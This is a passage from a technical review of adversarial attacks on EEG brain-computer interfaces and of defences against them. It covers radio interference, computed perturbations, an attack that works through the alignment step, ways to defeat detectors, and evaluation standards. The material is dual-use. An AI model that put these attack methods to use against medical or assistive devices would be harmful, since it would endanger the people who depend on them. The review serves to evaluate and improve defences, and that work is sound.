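| Random forest | 99 | 83 | 76 | 20 |
| Convolutional network | 99 | 37 | 26 | 20 |

Hossen and colleagues say that such attacks could cause false alarms or hide real seizures. For the convolutional network, their results show only false alarms. The test set had 125 segments, about 25 of them seizures, and the reported accuracy and precision are consistent with the network finding all 25. The network also labelled 79 of the 100 normal segments as seizures with the sine wave, 93 with the square wave and all 100 with the noise. Seizures usually produce larger voltages than normal activity, so adding a strong signal probably made normal segments look like seizures.

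The main limitation is that the researchers scaled the interference after recording it, so the experiment doesn't show how strong it would have been relative to EEG from a person's head.

*E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026) used radio to add random noise to EEG headsets, for privacy rather than as an attack. The noise was meant to limit what anyone analysing a group's data could learn about each individual. Ten people wore an open-source headset and looked at four flickering targets. Noise in the recordings averaged 28.8 µV with the radio on, compared with 21.5 µV from the sensors and surroundings alone. If the two sources are independent, the radio contributed about √(28.8² − 21.5²) ≈ 19 µV.

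That is a large voltage compared with those used in offline attacks. Zhang and Wu's budget of 0.1 on the P300 set corresponds to only 1 µV, if the raw recordings are in microvolts. Yet the radio lowered the SSVEP decoder's accuracy only from 72.5% to 69.4%. The drop would probably be larger for a single user, because the researchers pooled the data from all ten people and removed noise from it before decoding. Even so, the result fits the linear argument that random noise has to be far stronger than a computed perturbation to do the same damage. A radio attacker can deliver enough voltage but may struggle to give it the shape of a computed perturbation.

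The headset picked up more noise on an artificial head made of gel (about 53 µV) than on a person (29 µV). Kalupahana and colleagues attribute the difference to the wires that connected the gel head to a signal generator. Tests on a phantom, including the watermelon, may therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a wearer. Over distances of 1 to 10 metres, the noise varied by 7 µV on the person and 2.6 µV on the gel head, with no clear trend. The researchers attribute the larger variation on the person to small movements.

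Headsets also differed in how much of the signal they picked up. One Muse model picked up more than 70 µV on the electrode the researchers aimed the antenna at. When they aimed it at the reference electrode instead, another Muse model and an Emotiv headset picked up 10 to 16 µV on their most affected electrode and 2 to 8 µV on the others. An attacker couldn't assume that a signal tested on one headset would work on another.

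### How much strength the physical limits cost

An offline attacker can choose a separate waveform for every channel. A physical attacker has a few sources, which reach the decoder through the body, the wires and the BCI's own processing. If u(t) lists the waveforms from p sources, the perturbation on C channels is roughly

δ(t) = h ∗ [R M u(t)],

where M is a C × p matrix that gives the strength of each source on each channel, R is the referencing step and h ∗ stands for the filter.

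With one distant transmitter, p is 1, and every channel receives the same waveform at a different strength. Several sources close to the scalp would give more control, but tissue conducts current, so a voltage applied near one electrode also reaches its neighbours. This makes it hard to push the voltages at two adjacent electrodes in opposite directions, which a digital attack can do freely.

Referencing can remove much of the remaining interference. An EEG channel records the difference between an electrode and a reference electrode, so interference at the reference appears on every channel with the same shape and strength. Average referencing subtracts the mean of all channels, which removes the shared interference and leaves only the differences in its strength between channels.

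Filters limit the frequencies an attacker can use. A recording sampled 250 times a second covers frequencies up to 125 Hz, and a 4–40 Hz filter passes 36 Hz of that range. A perturbation with power spread evenly across the range would therefore lose about 71% of its power, or 5 dB. An attacker who knows the filter can avoid almost all of this loss by keeping the perturbation between 4 and 40 Hz.

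*Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) builds physical constraints into the computation of the attack. It models how signals spread over the scalp and requires the perturbation to look natural. Against EEGNet, the attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time. Comparing this rate with that of an unrestricted attack with the same budget shows how much the constraints weaken the attack.

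A linear decoder gives a rough estimate of how much larger the perturbation must be under this restriction. If the decoder's weights are normally distributed and one waveform reaches 22 channels with fixed strengths, the attacker needs a perturbation √22 ≈ 4.7 times as large in L2 norm as an unrestricted attacker does, a difference of about 13 dB. The difference shrinks towards zero if the strengths match a single spatial pattern on which the decoder relies. If average referencing removes the waveform completely, the attack fails at any power.

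A perturbation may still be small after a 13 dB increase, because very weak perturbations fool EEGNet offline. Rehman and Shafique's were about 46 dB below the signal, so the increase would put them about 33 dB below it, still weaker than Zhang and Wu's. But this calculation assumes that the attacker knows the strength on every channel and that the amplifier reproduces the waveform exactly. When Hossen and colleagues injected a plain sine wave, they found extra frequencies in the recording, as expected from the squared term.

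A direct test would compare a computed waveform with random noise of the same power, both sent by radio to a headset someone is wearing. Xie reports such a comparison for an armband that recognises hand gestures from muscle signals. Muscle signals are 100 to 1,000 times as strong as EEG, and drowning them out would take far more power, so Xie computed a small perturbation instead. Xie averaged the gradient over time and over the eight channels, which gave a continuous signal that did not need to be timed.

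Xie reports that, at a distance of one metre, the attack reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3%, while random noise reduced it to 75.2% and a fixed pattern in the style of *Brain-Hack* to 71.2%. The system output the attacker's chosen gesture about 25% of the time. These numbers may be unreliable, because another passage gives the accuracy under the same attack as 39.5%, and the results table lists the 23-point drop caused by random noise as not statistically significant, although the measurements varied by only about two points. The preprint also leaves unclear how much of the testing used live gestures and how much used a stored data set.

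Some attacks from earlier sections should be better suited to delivery by radio than a perturbation computed for each channel. The periodic pulse that activates a backdoor and the square wave that steers an SSVEP speller each use a single simple waveform and can start at any moment.

### Through the data link and software

An attacker who controls the link between headset and computer doesn't face these physical limits. Kalupahana and colleagues cite a study in which Xiao and colleagues stole data from a NeuroSky consumer headset, both from nearby and remotely, and inferred information from the data with about 71% accuracy.

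An adversarial example requires changing the data, not just reading it. But an attacker could still use stolen recordings to train a substitute decoder or compute a template for the person recorded. The missing experiment would alter a live stream with a computed perturbation, count the decoder's errors and measure the delay, which can't be measured from stored recordings.

Attackers can also target the programs that receive EEG. The security company IOActive (2016) remotely crashed a program called NeuroServer with a malformed file header. It also crashed the server programs of Neuroelectrics, a manufacturer, and OpenViBE, a free BCI package, by opening large numbers of network connections. These tests are ten years old, and the programs may have changed since. A crash stops the BCI rather than making it type the wrong letter, which can be just as serious for someone with no other way to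 communicate.

Evidence on implants comes mostly from devices that stimulate the brain. Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) reports that Belgian researchers took control of a neurostimulator with inexpensive hardware. Doctors use such devices to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and the article warns that an attacker could cause fatal brain damage. The researchers demonstrated only control of the device, and the injury is inferred from what it can do. The attack shows that an implant's wireless link can be insecure. Despite the headline, it didn't target a decoder, so it doesn't show how easily a perturbation would change a decoded word or movement.

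Bagley and colleagues extend the argument to tampered chips, altered firmware, ransomware and electromagnetic pulses that make a processor skip instructions. Much of their evidence comes from computers, network equipment and access cards, so they are arguing by analogy, but the concern is reasonable because BCIs contain similar parts. Their recommendations include requiring devices to prove their identity cryptographically and to accept only firmware with a valid signature.

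Such measures protect the link and the software but not the electrodes. If a false signal enters before the amplifier digitises the recording, the headset will encrypt it and certify it as genuine. Protection at that stage must come from the hardware or from checks on the signal. Kalupahana and colleagues list shielding and active electrodes, which amplify the signal before it travels along a wire, among the measures others have proposed. Hossen and colleagues warn that shielding adds weight and shielded sensors can still pick up deliberate interference.

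### Incidents and rules

All the attacks above are demonstrations by researchers, and none of the studies documents an attack on a person using a BCI in daily life. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. BCIs make many mistakes anyway, so a user who saw the wrong letter would have little reason to suspect an attacker, and without a stored recording an investigator couldn't check whether an attack had caused the error.

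Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples, but the article sets no perturbation budget or test. A decoder in a medical device that needs outside assessment would generally count as high-risk. The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, which fits altered EEG better than a flickering screen that changes the user's brain activity. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical device cybersecurity recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model and the results of security tests, including penetration tests, when applying to sell a device. The guidance is not binding and doesn't cover headsets sold only for games or meditation, although much of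 the evidence on radio attacks and stolen data comes from consumer and open-source headsets.

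## Experiments that compare defences

Two kinds of defence can still work when a false signal gets past encryption and shielding. Training can make the decoder less sensitive to small changes, or a separate program can detect the altered trial and reject it. Researchers have tried both on EEG, mostly with methods developed for images.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training searches for parameters θ that give a small loss L on recorded trials. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbed version of each trial instead:

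min over θ: E[max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any sample. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the designer's.

Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, alternated between finding perturbations that raise the loss and adjusting the parameters to lower it. Each training step starts with a batch of trials, typically 32, and their true labels. With the parameters fixed, the program adds random noise of at most ε to every sample and runs PGD for ten steps of size ε/5, which is enough to move a sample from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then holds the perturbed trials fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. Because the parameters have changed, it has to compute new perturbations for the next batch. Each update needs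 about eleven gradient computations with PGD, or two with FGSM, compared with one in ordinary training.

A linear decoder shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean trials. If a perturbation can change each input sample by at most ε, the worst one reduces the score for the right class by ε‖w‖₁, and each weight wᵢ contributes ε|wᵢ| to that reduction. Roughly, a weight raises the score under this perturbation only if its sample is shifted towards the right class by more than ε on average. Training shrinks the other weights, even though many weakly informative samples could together have improved clean accuracy.

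Adversarial training is still the most reliable defence for images, but its protection is far from complete. The usual test uses small pictures from CIFAR-10 and lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its range. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 87% of clean pictures and 46% of attacked ones correctly, while a similar network with ordinary training classified 95% of clean pictures correctly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% on clean pictures and 74% under AutoAttack. They used far more computing power and a huge number of generated training pictures, and projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Later networks may do somewhat better. EEG researchers can't easily copy this approach, since one person may supply only a few hundred trials.

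The first EEG comparisons included a 2023 benchmark by Meng and colleagues and a study by Li and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, both found that robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean trials. That is a serious drawback for a speller that already makes many mistakes and may never be attacked.

### Euclidean alignment

Chen and colleagues suspected that differences between recording sessions were part of the problem. Euclidean alignment, the rescaling described earlier for backdoors, removes much of these differences without labels. It multiplies each trial X in a session by R̄^(−1/2), where R̄ is the average of XXᵀ over the session. The average covariance of the aligned trials is then R̄^(−1/2) R̄ R̄^(−1/2), the identity matrix, for every session.

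Suppose that two neighbouring electrodes each have a variance of 5 and that their covariance is 4, because they pick up much the same background activity. (These values assume that each XXᵀ is divided by the number of samples, which only changes the overall scale.) Writing the rows of each matrix in brackets,

R̄ = [5, 4; 4, 5] and R̄^(−1/2) = [2/3, −1/3; −1/3, 2/3].

The aligned channels are (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and (2x₂ − x₁)/3. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0. Their sum is a third of the original sum, so alignment has weakened the activity that the electrodes share, but their difference is still x₁ − x₂. If an amplifier doubled all the voltages in the next session, R̄ would be four times as large, R̄^(−1/2) would be half as large, and the aligned trials would be unchanged.

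*Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, 2025) tested where to place Euclidean alignment in the processing sequence. It worked best after frequency filtering and before any spatial filtering. With that order and average referencing, a classical decoder distinguished imagined left- and right-hand movements in new people with 81.6% accuracy, without any labelled trials from them. Twenty labelled trials raised this only to 84.0%. EEGNet performed close to chance when the recordings were aligned without frequency filtering.

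### Adversarial training on aligned trials

Chen and colleagues aligned the data from each session and then trained adversarially on the aligned data. They evaluated three networks on five datasets, training on each person's earlier trials and testing on later ones. The table shows EEGNet's balanced accuracy in percent, first on clean trials and then under PGD with ε = 0.03, where ε is a multiple of the signal's standard deviation. "Adversarial 0.01" means that the training perturbations had ε = 0.01.

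| Signal | Ordinary | Adversarial 0.01 | Aligned, ordinary | Aligned, adversarial 0.01 | Aligned, adversarial 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, four classes | 61 / 8 | 56 / 34 | 70 / 35 | 73 / 51 | 71 / 59 |
| Motor imagery, six classes | 30 / 5 | 28 / 17 | 33 / 1 | 41 / 12 | 40 / 28 |
| Motor imagery, two classes | 64 / 17 | 64 / 43 | 65 / 23 | 68 / 37 | 71 / 53 |
| P300, six images | 61 / 51 | 60 / 54 | 67 / 50 | 69 / 57 | 70 / 63 |
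| Event-related potential, second set | 85 / 56 | 86 / 71 | 84 / 74 | 85 / 77 | 86 / 80 |

Without alignment, adversarial training lowered EEGNet's clean accuracy by five points on the four-class set and by about one point or less on the others. With alignment, it raised clean accuracy on all five sets. But on the six-class and two-class sets, adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 protected unaligned decoders better than aligned ones. Aligned decoders were better protected on these sets only with the larger training budget.

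Training with FGSM worked about as well as training with PGD and took much less time. Chen and colleagues also simulated live use on two datasets by updating R̄ after each new trial. Alignment still improved clean accuracy, and adversarial training improved it further, but the researchers ran no attacks in this setting.

### Why both accuracies might rise

Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment brings the sessions closer together and adversarial training then moves the decision boundary away from the trials. This explains the benefit for a decoder that has to work on another day. It doesn't fully explain why adversarial training goes from hurting performance on clean trials to improving it, because in the four-class experiment all the training trials came from a single session.

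The two-channel example suggests another reason. A motor-imagery decoder relies on differences between electrodes. Before alignment, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41, while each channel has one of √5 ≈ 2.24. Alignment leaves the difference unchanged but reduces each channel's standard deviation to 1. If the perturbation budget ε is a fraction of the channel's standard deviation, the evidence in the difference is now 2.24 times as large relative to the budget, so adversarial training is less likely to discard it.

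A third possibility is that adversarial training acts as data augmentation and stops a network from memorising a small training set. The results for larger networks fit this explanation. On all three motor-imagery sets, EEGNet, with 1,676 parameters, reached its best clean accuracy at a smaller training budget than DeepConvNet, with about 94,000. Changing the number of filters within one network design had a similar effect.

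*SAFE* contains the main evidence against a general benefit. It aligned the data for every method, trained EEGNet on all but one person and tested it on the person left out. Adversarial training with FGSM and a budget of 0.03 lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets. The largest loss, from 39% to 29%, was on what appear to be the same six-class recordings that Chen and colleagues used. In their experiments, the same kind of training with the same budget had raised clean accuracy from 33% to 43%.

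SAFE tested its decoder on new people, while Chen and colleagues tested theirs on later trials from the people in the training data. The amount of training data also differed, since SAFE's decoder learned from nine people and Chen and colleagues' from two blocks of one person's trials. Chen and colleagues still found gains when they added more blocks from the same person, so the amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. So far, the evidence supports aligned adversarial training for a decoder calibrated to its user, but not for one that has to work on new people without further changes.

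### An attack through the alignment step

Chen and colleagues computed every perturbation on trials that the software had already aligned. An attacker at the electrodes, or on the link before alignment, would instead perturb the original channels. This attacker can easily include alignment in the gradient calculation, because for a fixed R̄ alignment only multiplies the trial by the matrix A = R̄^(−1/2). The gradient for the original trial is Aᵀ times the gradient for the aligned one.

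In the two-channel example, a budget of ε = 0.01 allows a change of 0.0224 on each original channel. If the attacker raises one channel and lowers the other by that amount, the aligned channels also change by +0.0224 and −0.0224. The aligned channels have a standard deviation of 1, so these changes are more than twice the budget of 0.01 that the defender would have used on aligned trials. Real recordings have more channels and stronger correlations, which could make the difference larger.

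This also affects the table's comparison of aligned and unaligned decoders. On the four-class set, alignment without adversarial training raised EEGNet's accuracy under attack from 8% to 35%. Part of that gain may come only from the same ε permitting a weaker attack on the differences between channels. The effect can't be general, since alignment alone lowered accuracy under attack on the six-class set. A researcher could measure it by attacking both decoders through their full pipelines, with the same budget on the original channels.

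Adversarial training on aligned data would probably keep some of its benefit. When the attack's budget was 0.05, EEGNet adversarially trained with a budget of 0.03 got 50% of the four-class trials right, while the aligned network with ordinary training got 19%. Nobody has shown how much of this benefit would remain against an attack through the alignment step.

Updating R̄ after every trial creates another vulnerability. Suppose one of the first twenty trials contains an artifact that gives one channel a hundred times its normal power. If the channels are uncorrelated, the average power on that channel becomes (19 + 100)/20 ≈ 6 times the normal value. Alignment then reduces the channel to about 41% of its proper amplitude in the next trial, even though that trial is unaltered. A fixed matrix from clean calibration data avoids this problem but can't adapt to genuine changes during the session.

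### Ensembles, input transformations and random pruning

Chen, Jia and Wu followed the 2023 benchmark with one for aligned data in 2025. In a related study, *PAT* (2024), Chen, Jia and colleagues compared eight aligned defences. They trained EEGNet on the first 20% to 60% of a person's trials and tested it with PGD at budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training improved clean accuracy and robustness on all three motor-imagery sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the other seven defences and undefended EEGNet.

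| Defence | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 24 |
| TRADES | 60 | 45 |
| Shift consistency regularisation | 60 | 46 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60 | 46 |
| Self-ensemble adversarial training | 52 | 38 |
| Random self-ensemble | 41 | 29 |
| Input transformation | 55 | 23 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 50 | 42 |

The three best methods all extend adversarial training. TRADES trains the network to classify clean trials correctly and adds a penalty if its output changes under attack. Shift consistency regularisation also trains the network so that perturbations move its outputs in a consistent way. Adversarial weight perturbation finds a small change to the network's parameters that increases the loss, computes the training update with that change in place, and then removes the change. This favours parameters around which the loss is flat.

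The two ensemble defences were disappointing. Self-ensemble adversarial training averages the network's parameters from different stages of training. Random self-ensemble adds noise inside the network and averages the outputs of several runs. This second method was more accurate on trials with added random noise (49%) than on clean ones (41%), so the network may have become too dependent on the noise used in training.

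Input transformation, which changes each trial before classification, gave no protection. An attacker who knows the transformation can normally include it when computing the gradient, as Zhang and Wu did in 2019 with a conversion to spectrograms.

Stochastic activation pruning, which Meng and colleagues also tried against backdoors, lost only eight points of accuracy under PGD, but it needs a stronger test. The defence switches off a different random set of activations in each run of the network, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. An attacker can average the gradients of many runs, but the PGD formula in *PAT* uses one gradient per step. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used averaging to reduce the same defence to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Until someone tries this on EEG, the 42% accuracy under PGD is best read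 as an upper limit on the defence's accuracy under attack.

### Detecting perturbed trials

A detector is meant to identify altered trials without changing the decoder. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chen and Wu, 2022) tested three detectors, each based on one measurement from the network's last layer.

The first measurement is uncertainty. The network classifies the same trial several times while randomly switching off some of its units, and the detector measures how much the outputs vary. The second is local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many directions the data fill near the trial. With rᵢ the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, it is

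LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹,

and an altered trial should have a higher value than a clean one. The third is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which allows for directions in which clean trials vary a lot.

Chen and Wu trained the detectors on equal numbers of clean and altered trials and tested them on new people with a budget of 0.1. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation just large enough to change the output. For EEGNet on error-related potentials, its perturbations had a tenth the L2 norm of FGSM's. Chen and Wu measured the detectors' success by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random altered trial higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. The table shows the range of AUCs across the networks, in percent.

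| Signal | Attack | Uncertainty | Local dimensionality | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential | FGSM | 92–100 | 89–96 | 67–94 |
| Error-related potential | PGD | 94–100 | 90–97 | 71–94 |
| Error-related potential | Carlini–Wagner | 70–77 | 82–91 | 85–92 |
| Error-related potential | Black-box | 48–61 | 57–79 | 48–53 |
| Motor imagery | FGSM | 61–73 | 77–92 | 64–92 |
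| Motor imagery | PGD | 66–92 | 56–95 | 75–97 |
| Motor imagery | Carlini–Wagner | 56–63 | 72–80 | 69–82 |
| Motor imagery | Black-box | 46–71 | 62–87 | 53–81 |

The black-box attacks were harder to detect, but Chen and Wu also tested them differently. The white-box test included only perturbations that had changed the output, while the black-box test also included ones that had not, which are harmless to miss.

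The detectors sometimes failed to recognise a kind of attack that was missing from their training. After training on FGSM, the uncertainty detector had an AUC of 23–31% on Carlini–Wagner perturbations of error-related potentials. An AUC this far below 50% means that it usually ranked altered trials as less suspicious than clean ones. FGSM with a large budget probably pushes a trial deep into the wrong class, where the network is confident, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, where the network is uncertain. Reversing the detector's scores would have given an AUC of 69–77%, almost the same as when it was trained on Carlini–Wagner perturbations. The detectors based on local dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance kept most of their accuracy.

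AUC is also a poor guide to how a detector would perform in daily use. A P300 speller with fifteen repeats classifies 180 trials to select one character, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would reject about nine clean trials per character. Chen and Wu don't report how many attacks the detectors catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

From these results they conclude that a decoder needn't withstand strong white-box attacks completely, because a detector can catch them. That holds only if the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can minimise its score along with the decoder's confidence in the right class. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten image detectors this way in 2017, including one based on uncertainty, and Athalye and colleagues later defeated the detector based on local dimensionality. The attacker could also use a smaller perturbation budget. Rehman and Shafique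 needed only 0.005 to defeat an unprotected EEGNet, a twentieth of the budget in the detection tests. A detector may still be useful together with adversarial training, which works best against small perturbations, but somebody has to test the combination by attacking it as a whole.

### Robustness together with privacy

EEG can reveal a person's health and mental state, so people may not want to share recordings for adversarial training. *SAFE* keeps the recordings on each person's device and trains the network there with FGSM perturbations and adversarial weight perturbation. The network rescales its internal signals using the average and spread of the current batch of trials instead of values stored during training.

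This rescaling mattered most for clean accuracy. On the six-class set, federated training without any of the three methods gave 36% accuracy on clean trials and an average of 10% under white-box attacks. Adding only adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 26% but raised accuracy under attack to 20%. Adding batch rescaling as well raised them to 41% and 25%, and all three methods together gave 42% and 28%. On the five sets, SAFE's clean accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points higher than that of ordinary training on pooled data.

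One of its results shows why testing only with black-box attacks isn't enough. With batch rescaling but no adversarial training, accuracy was 41% under black-box attacks and 13% under white-box ones. The two black-box methods, which search for a perturbation by trying many inputs, failed to find the decoder's remaining weakness, possibly because a trial's output depends on the other trials in its batch, which makes the search harder. Batch rescaling also complicates live use, because the tests used eight trials at a time and a working BCI would have to wait for eight trials or include older ones.

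*PAT* uses some labelled calibration trials from the new user. It starts from either a network trained on other people's data or recordings perturbed to stop a model from learning who produced them. It then aligns the new user's trials, adds copies with slightly different amplitudes and trains adversarially. Chen and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 70% after adapting either a centrally trained or a federated network this way. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 66% and 67% respectively. Privacy and robustness therefore need not conflict. However, keeping recordings on a device doesn't guarantee privacy, because the shared parameters may still reveal information about them. SAFE assumes a trusted server and doesn't test for this leakage.

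### The lightweight network of June 2026

Chowdhury and Hossain propose that a small network resists attacks better because it has less capacity to learn noise-like patterns. Their network was 88% accurate on clean spectrograms and 73% accurate after an FGSM attack of unstated size. Its accuracy was 100.00%, 99.99% and 99.94% at budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, on pictures with values from 0 to 1.

A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, and a budget of zero allows only the clean picture. A successful attack therefore can't leave accuracy above its clean level. Label leaking, an effect known from image research, could explain accuracy above that level. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain list adversarial training as future work,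 but they mention a "robust model" in one figure, so it's unclear how they trained the networks in this test. Another possible cause is their ensemble of ten networks, each trained on a different nine tenths of the data. If the test trials came from the same data, nine of the ten networks had already trained on each of them.

The network's size is an unlikely explanation. If each pooling layer halves the picture's width and height, the last layer alone would have about 400,000 weights, while all of EEGNet has at most a few thousand parameters. Rehman and Shafique also found that the larger ShallowConvNet withstood small perturbations better than EEGNet.

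Chowdhury and Hossain describe PGD but report results only for FGSM. If PGD lowered accuracy far more than FGSM did, the apparent robustness would be an artefact of testing only with FGSM. Running PGD would take little time.

### Standards for testing a defence

Image researchers learned to distrust high accuracy under attack because many defences later failed. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on gradients that were misleading or useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients.

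In a careful test of a defence, researchers state the norm and size of the perturbation budget and use an attack with many steps from several random starting points. They also check whether the defence only hides gradients from the attacker, for example by trying perturbations made for another network or an attack that uses no gradients. Most importantly, they give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. A certificate, which proves that no perturbation within a given budget changes the decoder's output, would make such testing unnecessary within that budget, but none is yet useful for EEG decoders.

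| Work | Norm and scale stated | Strongest white-box attack | Check for hidden gradients | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned adversarial training | Yes | AutoAttack | Attack without gradients | Not through alignment |
| SAFE | Yes | AutoAttack | Attacks without gradients | Not through alignment, as far as described |
| Detectors | Yes | PGD and Carlini–Wagner | Different kinds of attack | No |
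| Lightweight network | Yes, for pictures | FGSM | No | No |
| Compressed decoders | Yes | PGD, five restarts | Transfer | Yes |

Of the defences that seem to work, aligned adversarial training has been tested in the way that comes closest to the standard. For EEGNet trained with FGSM at 0.03 on the four-class set, accuracy at the same attack budget was 56.7% under FGSM, 56.6% under PGD and 56.6% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so hidden gradients probably don't explain the result. Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack for only 20 iterations, whereas its gradient attacks usually run for 100, but the close agreement between the three accuracies suggests that more iterations would change little.

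Rehman and Shafique's study of compressed decoders meets every item, although they found that compression was not a defence. Aligned adversarial training still needs to be tested against an attack through the alignment step. This test needs no new recordings, and Chen and colleagues have published their code.

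## Studies with the user in the loop

The tests of defences used stored recordings, which leave out the user's reaction to a wrong output and its effect on the next signal.

### The loop as equations

Let iₜ be what the user intends at step t, xₜ the recorded signal, nₜ the background activity, δₜ the attacker's perturbation, yₜ the decoder's output and θₜ the decoder's parameters. One round of the loop is

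xₜ = g(iₜ, yₜ₋₁) + nₜ,

yₜ = f(xₜ + δₜ; θₜ),

iₜ₊₁ = h(iₜ, yₜ),

θₜ₊₁ = u(θₜ, xₜ + δₜ, yₜ).

If the user wants a Y but the speller types N, the next signal may contain an error-related potential (first equation), and the user next intends to delete the N (third equation). The last equation applies only to decoders that keep learning during use, where a successful perturbation can also poison later updates.

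An offline attack covers only the second equation. Its success rate could overstate the harm, because a live user may work around the fault, or understate it, because frustration and tiredness may weaken the signal.

*Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (2025) replays recorded trials in real time and updates a decoder as each one arrives, a design known as pseudo-online. Because the recordings are fixed, this design can't show how a user would react to the decoder. The paper acknowledges that both the updates and the form of the feedback can influence a real user's behavior.

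The display affects what the user can learn from the feedback. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* (2025) describes a system built for the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for people who use assistive technology. In training, a separate screen could show the user the decoder's classification and the thresholds for turning it into a command. The team left this screen off during the competition because the user had to concentrate on the game. A user who sees only the game can tell that something went wrong, but not whether the decoder or their own concentration caused it.

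### No computed attack on a live user

No published experiment seems to have applied a computed perturbation to a BCI while a participant was using it. The closest is the flickering Pong game by Upadhayay and Behzadan, whose players could see their mistakes and try to correct them. But the researchers didn't compute the flicker from the decoder, and they report total scores, which don't show whether players began to recover during a game. They also ask whether training could make users, as well as decoders, more resistant, but nobody has tested this.

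The radio attack by Armengol-Urpi and colleagues worked on real devices, but their main results don't measure how a user would respond.

In *Breaking the Loop*, Dhaya and Kanthavel simulated the whole loop, including the user, using FGSM and PGD on public EEG recordings. They report that accuracy fell by up to 30% and that the system's response did not match the user's intention in over 35% of cases. However, a simulated user can react only in ways the programmers chose. The paper's reference list also gives the same identifier for three different articles, which is another reason for caution.

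The missing experiment wouldn't have to put anyone at risk. Volunteers who had agreed to some tampering could copy words with a P300 speller while software added an adversarial template in some blocks, equally strong random noise in others and nothing in the rest. Researchers could measure how soon the volunteers noticed, what they tried, and whether their brain responses changed.

### Learning to steer a rotated cursor

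The best evidence on how users respond to a faulty decoder comes from research on learning. In these experiments, electrodes implanted in the brain record the activity of individual neurons, and a decoder turns it into the velocity of a cursor. Once the user has good control, the researchers secretly change the decoder. If u lists the firing rates and the original decoder computes the velocity v = Bu, a rotated decoder computes

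v = R(φ)Bu,

where R(φ) turns every movement by the angle φ. *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation* reports a recent example, in which two monkeys steered a cursor to eight targets arranged in a circle and the researchers rotated the decoder by 50 or 90 degrees.

According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, the brain can counteract such rotations in tens to hundreds of trials. The user has to rely mainly on vision to make the correction. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* explains that a BCI lets researchers alter the cursor's movement without altering the sensations from a moving limb.

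A user can compensate by re-aiming. If the cursor veers 50 degrees to the right, the user aims 50 degrees to the left of the target. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* also describes experiments in which researchers rotated the contribution of only some neurons to see whether those neurons adapt differently from the rest.

Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex*, tested one person paralysed in all four limbs, with electrodes in the parietal cortex. When the researchers changed how neurons moved the cursor, the participant learned to compensate by re-aiming, but did not adapt when no choice of aim could produce the necessary neural activity. In Caltech's *how brain learns new skills*, Sakellaridi points out that the experiments ran in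 one-hour blocks, so the brain may need more time to develop new patterns.

An example with two neurons shows why some decoder changes are hard to learn. Suppose the neurons always fire at the same rate z because of how they are connected. If the cursor's speed depends on the sum of their rates, the user can control it by changing z. If the decoder uses the difference instead, the speed is z − z = 0 whatever the user does. To move the cursor, the brain would first have to learn to fire the two neurons at different rates.

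Real recordings contain many more neurons, but their activity also stays close to a limited set of patterns, called the intrinsic manifold. Monkeys readily learn new mappings within this set but have much more difficulty with those outside it. A simulation in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* gave a similar result. Rotating an artificial network's activity within the manifold did not disrupt its reaching movements, but rotating it away from the manifold did.

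### Which attacks a user could undo

Re-aiming works only if the output still depends on what the user does. Users can correct for a rotated cursor because they can still move it in every direction. They could also correct for an attack that swapped Y and N in an SSVEP speller, because they would discover that looking at N types Y.

The user cannot avoid the template attack on the P300 speller in this way, because the speller usually types the attacker's character whichever character the user looks at.

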